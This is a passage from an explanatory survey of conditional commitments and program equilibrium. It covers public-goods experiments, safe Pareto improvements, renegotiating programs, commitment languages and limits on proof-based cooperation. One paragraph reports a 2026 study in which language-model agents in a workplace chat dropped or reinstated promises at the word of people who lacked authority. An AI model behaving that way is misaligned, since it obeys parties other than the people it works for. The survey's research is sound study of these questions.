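|---|---|---|
| **Known, equal payoffs** | 93% | 60% |
| **Private, unequal payoffs** | 81% | 53% |

The two methods started at similar levels and then diverged. Conditional offers allow players to propose an improvement without risk. Suppose three members contribute and get 18 points each, while the other two get 28 each. Either of those two can switch to offering to contribute only if all four others do. Nothing changes until both have switched, and then all five contribute and get 30 each.

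Participants did not follow this logic consistently, and only about half of their messages were risk-free in Reischmann's sense. Even so, 14 of the 20 groups with conditional offers settled on a stable outcome, and in all 14 nobody could have gained without someone else losing. With voluntary giving, eight groups settled on a stable outcome, and four of them met this standard. When payoffs were private, however, cooperation under conditional offers often broke down in the last rounds.

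The advantage is less clear when people can choose how much to give. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022), participants could send two messages of the form "I will contribute *x* if the total is *y*". When participants knew each other's payoffs, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, and contributions were significantly higher than with voluntary giving. When they didn't know each other's payoffs, voluntary giving did equally well. Participants who could send only one message contributed less in early rounds than those who could send two, but about as much in later rounds.

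These experiments involved repeated play, so they don't show whether strangers would find a good combination of offers in a single encounter.

### Software agents that stopped halfway

Heitzig and colleagues also tried the mechanism with software agents for a competition on AI and climate cooperation. The organisers supplied a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which trains agents by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

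In the simplest test, two regions chose what share of their emissions to avoid. Without commitments, each would avoid 30%, for a combined payoff of 1.442. The best they can do is avoid 60% each, for a combined payoff of 1.496. They can reach this in equilibrium if both publish the offer "60% if the average is at least 60%". The trained agents reached about 1.47, roughly halfway between the payoff without commitments and the best possible payoff.

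Heitzig and colleagues suspect the learning algorithm. Each agent treated the other as part of a fixed environment, although the other was learning too. A better offer also brings no reward until the other agent has learned to accept it.

The rule for selecting profiles also made excessive offers hard to correct. Agents sometimes agreed to avoid more emissions than was good for them. Adding a smaller offer had no effect while the larger one was in place, and withdrawing the larger one first could reduce all obligations to zero. When agents could rank their offers, the results improved somewhat in small groups but not in large ones, where a single badly chosen ranking could push everyone's obligations too high. Rewarding the agents for the group's success early in training made no significant difference. Heitzig and colleagues also ran the mechanism in a larger model of the climate and the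 economy, but found the results too inconclusive to use as evidence.

The algorithm's failure weakens Heitzig and colleagues' stated expectation that learning agents would reach good equilibria even more reliably than the simple rule does. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which identifies only which outcomes are stable.

### A version built for repeated adjustment

*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) describes the newest version of the mechanism, in which every player makes two statements per round. One can protect the current arrangement while the other proposes something better. If several profiles fit, the rule picks one at random. It then rewrites everyone's statements to match the chosen profile and announces them as the starting point for the next round. This discourages players from lowering their contributions, because they can see that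 doing so would probably end the arrangement.

Oechssler proves that play eventually reaches outcomes that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. The proof assumes that players accept only changes that leave them at least as well off if nobody else changes anything, and that they avoid statements that could commit them to something worse than they have now. They don't need to know each other's preferences, and some may not care what the others contribute. The theorem also covers games in which contributing nothing is not a dominant strategy.

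Players have to treat the rewritten statements as a forecast of what the others will do next, even though they know the rule may have changed what the others submitted. Oechssler defends this by arguing that players have no other information and never have to contribute more than they have already agreed to. Convergence may also be slow, which matters for climate conferences that meet once a year.

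Oechssler cites a 2025 experiment by Casari, Ordaz Cuevas and Tavoni in which conditional contributions worked in larger groups, of up to 15 people. A fundraiser for Ukraine that Oechssler helped to organise used a related rule, under which people promised to give *X* euros if at least *X* people promised that much or more. For example, if 50 people promise 50 euros each, they give 2,500 euros in total. The campaign raised more than 60,000 euros, but that total doesn't show whether an ordinary appeal would have raised less.

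## Private information and incompatible demands

Most of the results so far assume that every player knows the payoffs and that the players settle on the same equilibrium. Players who can read each other's programs perfectly can still end up in a damaging conflict if an important fact is hidden, or if each commits to terms that the other's commitment rules out.

### A strong country that cannot show its strength

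*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) takes its main example from research on the causes of war. Two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 2's army is either weak or strong, and only country 2 knows which.

This can end in war. Suppose, for example, that the territory is worth 100, fighting costs each side 10, and country 2 has a 30% chance of winning if it is weak and a 70% chance if it is strong. By fighting, a weak country 2 can expect 30 − 10 = 20 and a strong one 70 − 10 = 60. Country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that country 2 is strong.

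- If country 1 offers 60, country 2 accepts in either case, and country 1 keeps 40.
- If country 1 offers 20, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights. Country 1 gets 80 in the first case and 30 − 10 = 20 in the second, which averages 65.

Country 1 therefore offers 20, and war follows whenever country 2 is strong. In that case a division of 30 for country 1 and 70 for country 2 would have been better for both, since war gives them 20 and 60.

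A strong country 2 could try to solve this problem by proving its strength. Economists have found that hidden facts often come out when proof is possible, because those with good news reveal it and everyone else then treats silence as bad news. DiGiovanni and Clifton add a detail that stops this process. Country 2 has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assess its army will also learn which. Suppose that if country 1 launches a sneak attack on the right place, it gains 15 and country 2 loses 30, but if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 20. Country 1 won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 2.5 on average. After an inspection it would attack, whether or not there was also a war. A strong country 2 that admitted the inspectors would get an offer of 60 and then lose 30, so it keeps them out and fights.

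### Disclosing a fact only to those who reciprocate

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a commitment device with two parts. One determines which players learn the owner's private information, and the other selects an action. Both depend on the devices the other players submitted.

In the war example, the two countries could submit devices that carry out the following plan. Country 2 admits the inspectors and receives 70 if it is strong and 20 if it is weak, while country 1 leaves the weak point alone. If country 1 submits any other device, country 2's device keeps the inspectors out and rejects every offer. If country 2 submits any other device, country 1 fights.

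Under this plan, country 1 expects ¾ × 80 + ¼ × 30 = 67.5, compared with 65 before. If it deviated, it would cause a war in every case and expect only ¾ × 60 + ¼ × 20 = 50. A strong country 2 gets 70 instead of 60, and a weak one gets 20 either way. Country 2 can safely admit the inspectors because country 1 has already bound itself not to exploit what they find.

The general result is another folk theorem. A set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

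- Some joint plan produces it. The plan may depend on everybody's true private facts.
- Each player, knowing only its own private facts, expects at least as much as the others could hold it to. The others may share their facts among themselves when they punish a player, but they keep them from the player they are punishing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton build on a theorem by Françoise Forges for players who can't prove their private facts. Her theorem needs a third condition, that nobody gains by misreporting. The plan above would fail this condition, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 70 instead of 20. Many efficient plans fail for the same reason, and verified disclosure makes them achievable.

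The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Players must start with the same probabilities for the hidden facts and share a random signal that they all trust. Each must be able to prove its exact private facts and unable to fake them, which in practice would require inspectors or a cryptographic proof. The devices also recognise only the exact devices they expect, so they are as fragile as the exact-match program.

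To remove this last weakness, DiGiovanni and Clifton extend grounded FairBot, the simulating program that cooperates outright with a small probability *e*. They call the new program ϵGroundedFairSIRBot, where SIR stands for "strategic information revelation". Other programs can run it in two modes:

- In disclosure mode, it reveals its owner's facts outright with probability *e*. Otherwise it runs the other programs in both modes. It reveals the facts to a player whose program discloses in return and also carries out its part of the plan or of the agreed punishment.
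- In action mode, it first checks whether the other programs disclose. If one doesn't, it punishes. If all do, it usually runs them again to see how they act, and cooperates if they all cooperate.

A program can't cooperate outright before it knows the facts on which the plan depends. The chain of simulations is therefore certain to stop only when the random numbers fall below *e* at two successive levels. All the programs read the same random numbers, so they stop together. With *e* = 0.01, it takes about 10,000 levels on average to get two such numbers in a row, and the calls multiply from one level to the next. Storing and reusing results, as Cooper and colleagues do in a similar design, would presumably help.

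As with grounded FairBot, a larger *e* reduces computation but allows more exploitation. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a player who deviates can gain at most 1/(1 − *e*)² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. This bound is about 2% of that payoff when *e* is 0.01 and 11% when it is 0.05.

Publishing a program can reveal the private information it should protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy code separate from the private data. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box that reports only the agreed outputs and deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else.

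### Two commitments that miss each other

Agents can also fail to cooperate when neither has private information. DiGiovanni and colleagues use a small bargaining game in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The owners meet only if both assistants choose the same time slot.

| | Column picks Slot 1 | Column picks Slot 2 | Column picks Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
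| **Row picks Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Meeting in Slot 1 and meeting in Slot 2 are both efficient, but Row prefers Slot 1 and Column prefers Slot 2. If Row submits "always Slot 1" and Column submits "always Slot 2", both get 0.

Each program can still be the best choice given what its owner believes. Suppose Row thinks that Column has submitted either a flexible program, with probability *r*, or "always Slot 2", with probability 1 − *r*. The flexible program picks Slot 1 if it reads the text "always Slot 1" and picks Slot 2 otherwise. Insisting on Slot 1 gives Row an expected payoff of 3*r*, while conceding Slot 2 guarantees it 1. Row therefore insists whenever *r* is more than 1/3, and Column may reason the same way about Row. DiGiovanni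 and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium, meaning that each program is optimal given its owner's beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

The flexible program already responds to the other player's commitment, which contributes to the problem because the more likely Column is to give way to a rigid demand, the more Row gains by making one. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs each want 60% of a resource. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one. But this promise would encourage the other AI to demand more, so both may prefer to make unconditional demands.

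Column could instead accept a rigid demand only some of the time. Suppose it considers an average of 2 each fair, which the players could get by tossing a coin between Slots 1 and 2. If Column accepts "always Slot 1" with a probability just below 2/3, Row averages slightly less than 2 and gains nothing by insisting. However, Column must actually refuse the rest of the time, and it loses 1 with each refusal. If the players have different ideas of what is fair, they will still sometimes choose different slots.

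### The race to commit first

If players can publish at different times, whoever publishes first has the advantage. Once Column has read "always Slot 1", its best response gives it a payoff of 1 and Row a payoff of 3. Each player therefore wants to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents that care only about the consequences of their actions may commit too soon, sometimes with disastrous results. The classic illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel leaves the other no good alternative to swerving, but if both do this at once, they crash.

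Software agents can also commit to incompatible demands if news of a commitment takes time to arrive. In DiGiovanni's example, each AI locks a successor into demanding 60% before it can verify what the other has done.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, has published a model of this timing problem. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, divides the interaction at a time *T*, when each agent first knows the single program to which the other has committed. After *T*, the programs determine what each agent demands and what it does if the demands are incompatible. Before *T*, an agent can do three kinds of things:

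- It can commit to limits on the program it will choose later. For example, it could bind itself to norms of impartial bargaining now and settle its actual demand after learning more.
- It can open or close a channel through which it learns about the other agent's commitments.
- It can prepare, for instance by thinking longer or by developing better ways to commit.

An agent in this model can therefore make a partial commitment early without fixing its final demand.

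Closing a channel can help because an early demand works only if the other side receives it. Suppose Column wants to submit a sophisticated program but can't yet make it credible. If Column visibly stops receiving messages until it can, Row gains nothing by committing early to "always Slot 1", because Column won't read it in time to give way. DiGiovanni acknowledges that this is risky, since Row may do the same, and both would then choose their programs without knowing what the other had done.

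The model leaves out private information and third parties. It also does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, so it describes how incompatible demands can arise but does not predict how often they will.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. The coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 looks like one, because it gives each player 2 instead of the 0 they get by missing each other. But the players must agree to it before they know they will miss each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why they might refuse, even if they can sign binding contracts. If each expects the other to give way, each expects to get 3 and turns down 2. Even a player with doubts has a reason to claim this confidence, because the claim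 may lead the other to concede.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that leave every player at least as well off, whatever would otherwise have happened. They call these changes safe Pareto improvements. Players can accept such a change without agreeing on how likely each outcome was.

In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country delegates the decision to a commission of experts, which can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both commissions will arm by default, and if both then demand the desert, the countries go to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the countries instruct their commissions to leave the armies at home, but to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as war. The table lists Aliceland's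 payoff first.

| | Default, with armies | New instructions, as the commissions value them | New instructions, real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first two columns of payoffs are identical, so the commissions have the same incentives to demand the desert as before. Where they would have fought a war, they now have a harmless dispute worth 1 to each country, and the other outcomes stay the same. In one equilibrium of the default game, for example, each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4. War then breaks out one time in sixteen, and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise this to 1. The countries benefit without having to know that the commissions would play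 this equilibrium.

This argument assumes that the commissions never choose a strictly dominated action, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Each country's instruction must also apply only if the other country gives the matching one. Otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour and get a payoff of 5.

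The commissions must actually treat the harmless dispute as if it were a war. If they responded to the real payoffs instead, demanding the desert would strictly dominate refraining. Both would demand it, and the change would no longer be safe, because a country that would have got 2 under the default could end up with 1.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method by letting the players choose harmless tokens and commit in advance to what each pair of tokens leads to. In their version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, while every other outcome gives the two drivers a total of 6. Under one of their schemes, if both drivers choose the token marked "dare" rather than "swerve", they take an outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing, and pay 24 to whoever holds a certain contract. This leaves each driver with −9, as a crash would, so their incentives are unchanged, and they can sell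 the contract to an outside bettor beforehand. If each driver dares with probability 1/6, as in one equilibrium, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, to a bettor with accurate beliefs. Selling it at that price raises the drivers' expected total from 5.33 to 6.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues build safe Pareto improvements into the programs themselves. A renegotiation program consists of a default program and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones:

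```
renegotiate(other_program):
    if other_program is not a renegotiation program:
        do what my_default does against other_program
    else:
        outcome = result of my_default against its_default
        if both rules replace outcome with the same improvement:
            play my part of the improvement
        else:
            play my part of outcome
```

Suppose that Row's default is "always Slot 1" and Column's is "always Slot 2", and that both players add the rule "if we would miss each other, meet in Slot 3". The programs then proceed as follows:

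1. Each program recognises the other as a renegotiation program.
2. Each works out that the defaults would choose different slots, giving 0 to both players.
3. Both rules replace this outcome with Slot 3.
4. Both programs pick Slot 3, and each player gets 1.

Row's demand is as firm as before. If Column submits a plain "always Slot 2", Row's program still picks Slot 1, and both still get 0.

An improvement doesn't have to be a compromise. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention two parties who, instead of going to war over a territory, award it by a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would. In the earlier war example, this would give a strong country 2 an expected 70 and country 1 an expected 30, because neither would suffer the losses of fighting.

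A player might still fear that adding such a rule will weaken its position. This could happen against the flexible program described earlier, which gives way only when it reads the exact text "always Slot 1". Row's renegotiation program has a different text, so the flexible program would pick Slot 2, and Row would get 0 instead of 3.

DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming players are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. When no renegotiation happens, other programs must respond to a renegotiation program exactly as they would to its default. A player then never expects to lose by adding a renegotiation rule to its program. If players also choose to renegotiate when they expect the same payoff either way, all of them will use renegotiation programs.

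DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that it is implausible that a player would punish a program for a feature that doesn't affect how the program treats that player. This is less certain when agents know only a few broad facts about each other. In the research agenda, DiGiovanni considers an agent that refuses to renegotiate and demands more from anyone who does. A player who expected to meet such agents might prefer not to renegotiate.

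Renegotiation could also encourage agents to demand more, because incompatible demands then do less harm. DiGiovanni describes an agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart renegotiates, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't. Agreeing to renegotiate doesn't weaken the counterpart's position, since it faces the same demand either way. But the prospect of renegotiation still raised that demand, and researchers disagree about whether agents need to rule this out.

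An agent that hastily commits to a crude demand may be unable to add a renegotiation rule later. The agenda therefore recommends that AI developers avoid accidentally removing this option.

### Disagreement about the improvement

The players may want different improvements. Row's rule could replace a missed meeting with Slot 1, while Column's rule replaces it with Slot 2. The rules don't match, so both programs fall back on their defaults and both players get 0. Renegotiation doesn't seem to remove the bargaining problem, because the players now have to agree on a rule instead of a slot.

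Oesterheld and Conitzer call this difficulty the selection problem. They reply that a player can benefit without solving it by accepting whatever safe improvement the others demand, provided that no further safe improvement is possible. Row would accept Slot 2 in place of a missed meeting and get 1 instead of 0. The instructions would also have to cover the case in which every player does this, which Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a smaller problem.

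DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a fuller reply, in which each program lists a set of improvements that its owner would accept. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. Otherwise, the defaults apply. Lotteries over the slots make intermediate payoffs possible.

Under conditions like those for simple renegotiation, players have no reason to avoid lists that guarantee each player its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for each player, which is what a player gets by conceding completely.

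To see why, suppose the players' lists would otherwise have no outcome in common. Row can add to its list every outcome that gives Column exactly 1 and Row between 1 and 3. None of these is better for Column than conceding Slot 1, so Column has no reason to respond by bargaining harder. Column can likewise add every outcome that gives Row exactly 1 and Column between 1 and 3. Both lists now include the outcome where each player gets 1, so neither gets less than that.

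Row has a reason not to add more generous outcomes, such as 2 for each player, to its list. If Row added that outcome, Column could remove Slot 1 from its own list and hold out for 2 instead of 1.

The lists have to depend on the other player's program. If Row always accepted the outcome (1, 1), the selection rule might choose it even when Column would have agreed to something better for Row. The players also need the same selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this doesn't bring the conflict back. The players can achieve the same results under any rule by changing their lists, so neither has a reason to prefer a particular one.

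This reply only partly answers the objection. It protects the players from getting 0 but doesn't get them the 2 each that a coin toss would give. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no better guarantee is possible under their assumptions, even if the programs renegotiate over many rounds and improve the outcome each time. Each player may expect the other to offer almost everything in the last round, and so concede only a tiny amount in every round. If both do this, they finish barely above 1.

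The result also assumes that players submit their programs simultaneously and can verify how each program would have responded to others. According to DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, the algorithm also needs reworking. The algorithm offers the fallback outcome to any program that uses the same kind of list, even one that bargains more aggressively because the fallback exists. Offering the fallback only to programs that don't do this appears to solve the problem, but DiGiovanni had not yet confirmed this formally.

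Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often players would face a selection problem. They generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player, and computed which safe improvements were available in each game. Letting players pay each other made improvements based on tokens much more common and much larger. It also tended to make choosing between improvements harder, because the players could then disagree over how to divide the gains.

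## Languages for stating conditions and their limits

An agent can make its commitments depend only on conditions that its language can express. The commitments described so far rely on comparing texts, proving statements, running simulations or publishing schedules. A richer language can express more conditions, but it also makes it harder to work out what a set of commitments requires, and in the richest languages no procedure can work this out in every case.

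### Debtor, creditor, condition and result

One of the simplest languages comes from research on multi-agent systems, in which independent software agents deal with each other. Munindar Singh, Pınar Yolum, Amit Chopra and others developed it, largely to describe business transactions. A commitment has four parts, which Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, writes as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent).

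In a conditional commitment, the debtor owes the creditor a result (the consequent) if a condition (the antecedent) comes true. For example, C(merchant, customer, pay, goods) means that the merchant is committed to delivering the goods if the customer pays.

Such a commitment has a life cycle, which Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, describes in terms of the following steps.

| Step | What happens | In the sale |
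|---|---|---|
| **Create** | The debtor makes the commitment | The merchant offers the goods |
| **Detach** | The condition comes true | The customer pays, so the merchant now owes the goods outright |
| **Discharge** | The result comes true | The merchant delivers |
| **Cancel** | The debtor withdraws | The merchant takes back the offer |
| **Release** | The creditor frees the debtor | The customer no longer wants the goods |
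| **Delegate** | The debtor passes the duty to a new debtor | A warehouse takes over the delivery |
| **Assign** | The creditor passes the claim to a new creditor | The customer gives the claim to a friend |

A debtor violates a commitment if the condition comes true but the result never does. The two can happen in either order, so a merchant who delivers before the customer pays has also kept the commitment.

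The right to cancel a commitment needs limits. Row's commitment in the donation game would be worthless if Row could cancel it after Column had cooperated. Yolum and Singh's *Commitment Machines* notes that a debtor who cancels usually takes on another commitment as compensation.

The life cycle also determines who may change a commitment, and language-model agents often get this wrong. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested them in a scripted workplace chat. Smaller models kept promises even after the creditor released them from the obligation, while larger ones dropped promises when anyone told them to. Nearly all obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. Telling the models who may release a promise stopped them from deferring to people who lacked the authority.

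Newer systems store the life cycle explicitly. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that delegates work creates a record with the two parties, the requested outcome, the terms and the current stage. A version number in the record identifies the terms that the parties have proposed or agreed.

### Two offers that never take effect

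Suppose the merchant and the customer both publish a cautious offer:

- C(merchant, customer, pay, goods)
- C(customer, merchant, goods, pay)

A merchant may commit to deliver goods if the customer pays, while the customer commits to pay if the merchant delivers. If each waits for the other, neither condition comes true, so neither commitment becomes unconditional, or "detached". Yolum and Singh describe this as a deadlock in *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession* (2007). Neither party has violated a commitment, because an agent complies as long as it discharges all its detached commitments.

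Two conditional commitments can deadlock even when their conditions refer to commitments instead of actions. If each party becomes unconditionally obliged to do its part only once the other is, neither obligation can arise first.

The rule for published schedules would give a different result for the same two offers because it selects the largest feasible profile, in which the customer pays and the merchant delivers. In Singh's language, a duty arises only when an event triggers it.

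Yolum and Singh solve this by having the parties take turns making small concessions. In their example, the customer values the goods at 2 and the payment at −1, and the merchant's values mirror the customer's. A promise counts for half as much as the act, and a conditional promise for a quarter.

| Latest step | Customer | Merchant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer offers to pay if the goods arrive** | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
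| **Merchant offers to deliver if the customer pays** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **Merchant drops its condition** | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Customer drops its condition** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Merchant delivers** | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| **Customer pays** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Each step leaves the party that takes it worse off, but the other party gains more than the first loses. Yolum and Singh prove that the sale goes through if both parties keep making such concessions. The reasoning resembles Schelling's proposal to split a large contribution into many small ones.

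However, nothing forces the parties to continue. A merchant who distrusts the customer may never drop its condition, leaving the deadlock in place. The last step also reduces the customer's value from 1.50 to 1.00, so the customer needs a reason to keep its promise. In Singh's model, a commitment can name an organisation that provides one, such as eBay, which might penalise a seller who fails to deliver.

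### A logic for "I cooperate if you do"

In *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) use a richer language, based on logic. A program is a decision tree, and each branch has a condition called a guard. Row can write "I cooperate if Column does" as the guard

(Column : ○ do(cooperate)),

where ○ means "at the next step". If the guard is true, Row cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Both players act at the next step, so the guard refers to what Column does at the same moment.

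Guards can combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". They can refer to the past, the future and the agent's own actions. In a repeated game, for instance, an agent can commit to defecting if the other player has ever defected or ever will.

Van der Hoek and colleagues don't run these programs. They go through the possible outcomes and call an outcome coherent if every action in it agrees with its guard. The number of coherent outcomes depends on how the guards fit together:

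| Row cooperates if and only if | Column cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| (always cooperates) | Row cooperates | Both cooperate |
| Column cooperates | Row cooperates | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Column cooperates | Row defects | None |
| Row defects | (any guard) | None |
| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | All four |

An outcome is coherent if it is consistent with what the agents have published, regardless of payoffs. Unlike the exact-match program, guards don't depend on wording. If Column replaces "Row cooperates" with "it is not the case that Row doesn't cooperate", the coherent outcomes stay the same.

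The language also handles larger groups. Suppose three members of a committee of five publish "I vote yes if and only if a majority does", and the other two publish "I vote yes if and only if everybody does". These commitments are consistent with all five voting yes, all five voting no, or only the first three voting yes, which also passes the motion.

A computer can quickly check whether a given outcome is coherent, but finding out whether any coherent outcome exists is much harder. Thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion possible outcomes. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that the existence problem is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

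The proof turns a logical formula into a set of commitments. Each true-or-false variable in the formula becomes an agent that may choose either value. One extra agent has a guard that lets it act normally if the formula is true. If the formula is false, the guard requires the agent to stay idle if and only if it acts, which is impossible. A coherent outcome therefore exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem, and counting the coherent outcomes is at least as hard.

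These difficulties disappear if the agents' decisions don't depend on each other in a circle. Van der Hoek and colleagues show that there is then exactly one coherent outcome, which a computer can find by working through the decisions in order. Guards that refer only to past actions, like those of tit for tat after its opening move, always meet this requirement. But the requirement rules out two agents who each publish "I cooperate if you do" for a single simultaneous choice.

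### Questions that no program can always answer

In a general-purpose programming language, even checking one program can be impossible. Suppose Row wants a procedure that reads any program and decides whether it cooperates with Row. Column could take some other program, *q*, and submit this:

```
wait_then_cooperate(other_text):
    run q until it stops
    cooperate
```

This program cooperates if *q* eventually stops, and otherwise it never acts. Row's procedure would therefore have to decide whether *q* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

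Banning programs that run forever doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose Row has a predictor that always stops and always gives the right answer. Column can include a copy of it in the following program:

```
contrary(other_text):
    if predictor(contrary) == "cooperates with Row":
        defect
    else:
        cooperate
```

The program `contrary` also always stops, but it does the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts it will do, so the predictor is wrong about at least one program. If every program in a language stops, and the language is rich enough to express `contrary`, it cannot express a perfect predictor of its own programs.

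Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953. He proved that if a property depends only on what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Such properties include "cooperates with me", "never exploits anyone" and "behaves as my program does". The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Many individual programs are still easy to assess, such as one that always defects.

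### Contracts that identify each other by number

Some languages can state conditions that no program can check. In *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2009), Peters and Szentes wanted to make sense of laws such as Pennsylvania's tax exemption for residents of states with a "reciprocal" agreement. Such an agreement seems to exempt residents of any state that exempts residents of any state that does the same, and so on without end. In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Celik and Peters note that other economists avoid this regress by restricting which contracts the players may use.

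Peters and Szentes instead give every text a number, called its Gödel code. A contract is then a rule that selects an action based on the code of the other player's contract. A contract that cooperates only with copies of itself must refer to its own code. Writing the code into the contract doesn't work, because this changes the text and therefore the code.

They solve this with a template *c*ₓ that has a blank, *x*. The template cooperates if the other contract's code matches the result of the following steps, and otherwise it defects:

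1. Decode the number *x* to get a template.
2. Fill that template's blank with *x*.
3. Take the code of the completed contract.

Filling the blank in *c*ₓ with the code of *c*ₓ itself completes the contract. Decoding this number gives back the template, and filling the template's blank with the same number gives the completed contract. The contract therefore cooperates only with contracts that have the same code as itself. The method resembles that of Howard's program, which uses one quoted passage twice.

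So far this is another exact-match program, but Peters and Szentes allow any rule that a formula of arithmetic can define, including rules that no computer could carry out. A contract can cooperate with every contract that describes the same function as a given one, however it is worded, so an extra space would make no difference. Every such condition is either true or false, so a contract never runs forever without selecting an action. Peters and Szentes count both features as advantages over programs.

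The disadvantage is that it may be impossible to tell whether a condition is true. Peters and Szentes want players to deduce from the contracts what they must do, and a court to provide redress if someone doesn't do it. By Rice's theorem, no computer could reliably make this deduction for the condition about equivalent functions. Their folk theorem doesn't depend on such conditions, since the contracts in its proof are computable. However, those contracts recognise only exact codes, so they are as fragile as other exact-match programs. The extra expressive power therefore doesn't give software agents a usable way to fix that fragility.

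The contracts in Peters and Szentes (2012) also let a player commit to a set of actions and choose among them later, so the player can act on private information without revealing it in the contract. Even so, Peters and Szentes find that when players have private information, these contracts can support fewer outcomes than a central designer could.

### The price of a checkable condition

Designers can avoid undecidable questions by restricting the language. Tennenholtz's programs have no loops, and contribution schedules contain only amounts. A computer can then work out the outcome of every set of commitments, though this may take a long time. But programs in such a language can't run arbitrary programs or search for proofs of unlimited length. An agent whose behaviour comes from a neural network would also have to submit a simpler program to act for it, because the language can't describe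 the network.

Another option is to accept any program but limit the effort spent on checking it, as DUPOC does. The checking agent then defects against some programs that would have cooperated, and the outcome can depend on the effort limit, which is unrelated to either player's willingness to cooperate.

Agents can also ignore each other's programs and respond only to observable actions. The customer in the sale doesn't need to know how the merchant's software works, because it can see whether the goods have arrived. But somebody has to act first and rely on the other's promise. If the agents choose simultaneously and only once, neither can observe the other's action in time. Simulation can partly substitute for observation, since grounded FairBot responds to an action it has observed in a simulation, but this works only if the simulated program stops.

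### When a failed search is hard to prove

A limit on proof length creates a further problem when programs reason about each other's searches. If DUPOC searches for a proof and fails, it defects. One might expect another program with the same budget to be able to prove this. Duclaux and colleagues show that it can't always do so, using a self-defeating program called AntiBot:

```
antibot(k)(other_text):
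    if a proof of at most k symbols shows that
       antibot(k) defects against its own copy:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Suppose that whenever a search with budget *k* fails, there is a proof of at most *k* symbols that the program takes its default action. Let AntiBot play against a copy of itself.

1. If AntiBot found a proof that it defects, it would cooperate. A sound system can't prove something false, so the search must fail.
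2. AntiBot therefore takes its default action and defects.
3. By the supposition, some proof of at most *k* symbols shows that AntiBot defects.
4. This is exactly the proof that AntiBot was looking for, so its search would have succeeded, which contradicts the first step.

The supposition is therefore false. One can prove that AntiBot defects by checking the finitely many strings of up to *k* symbols, but every such proof is longer than *k* symbols.

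`contrary` and AntiBot both do the opposite of what somebody predicts they will do. `contrary` shows that no predictor is right about every program, and AntiBot shows that even a true and provable prediction can take more computation than a program with the same computational limit can do.

### A match that nobody can call

AntiBot is an artificial example, but the same problem affects ordinary matches. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CUPOD:

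```
cupod_troll(k)(other_text):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows that
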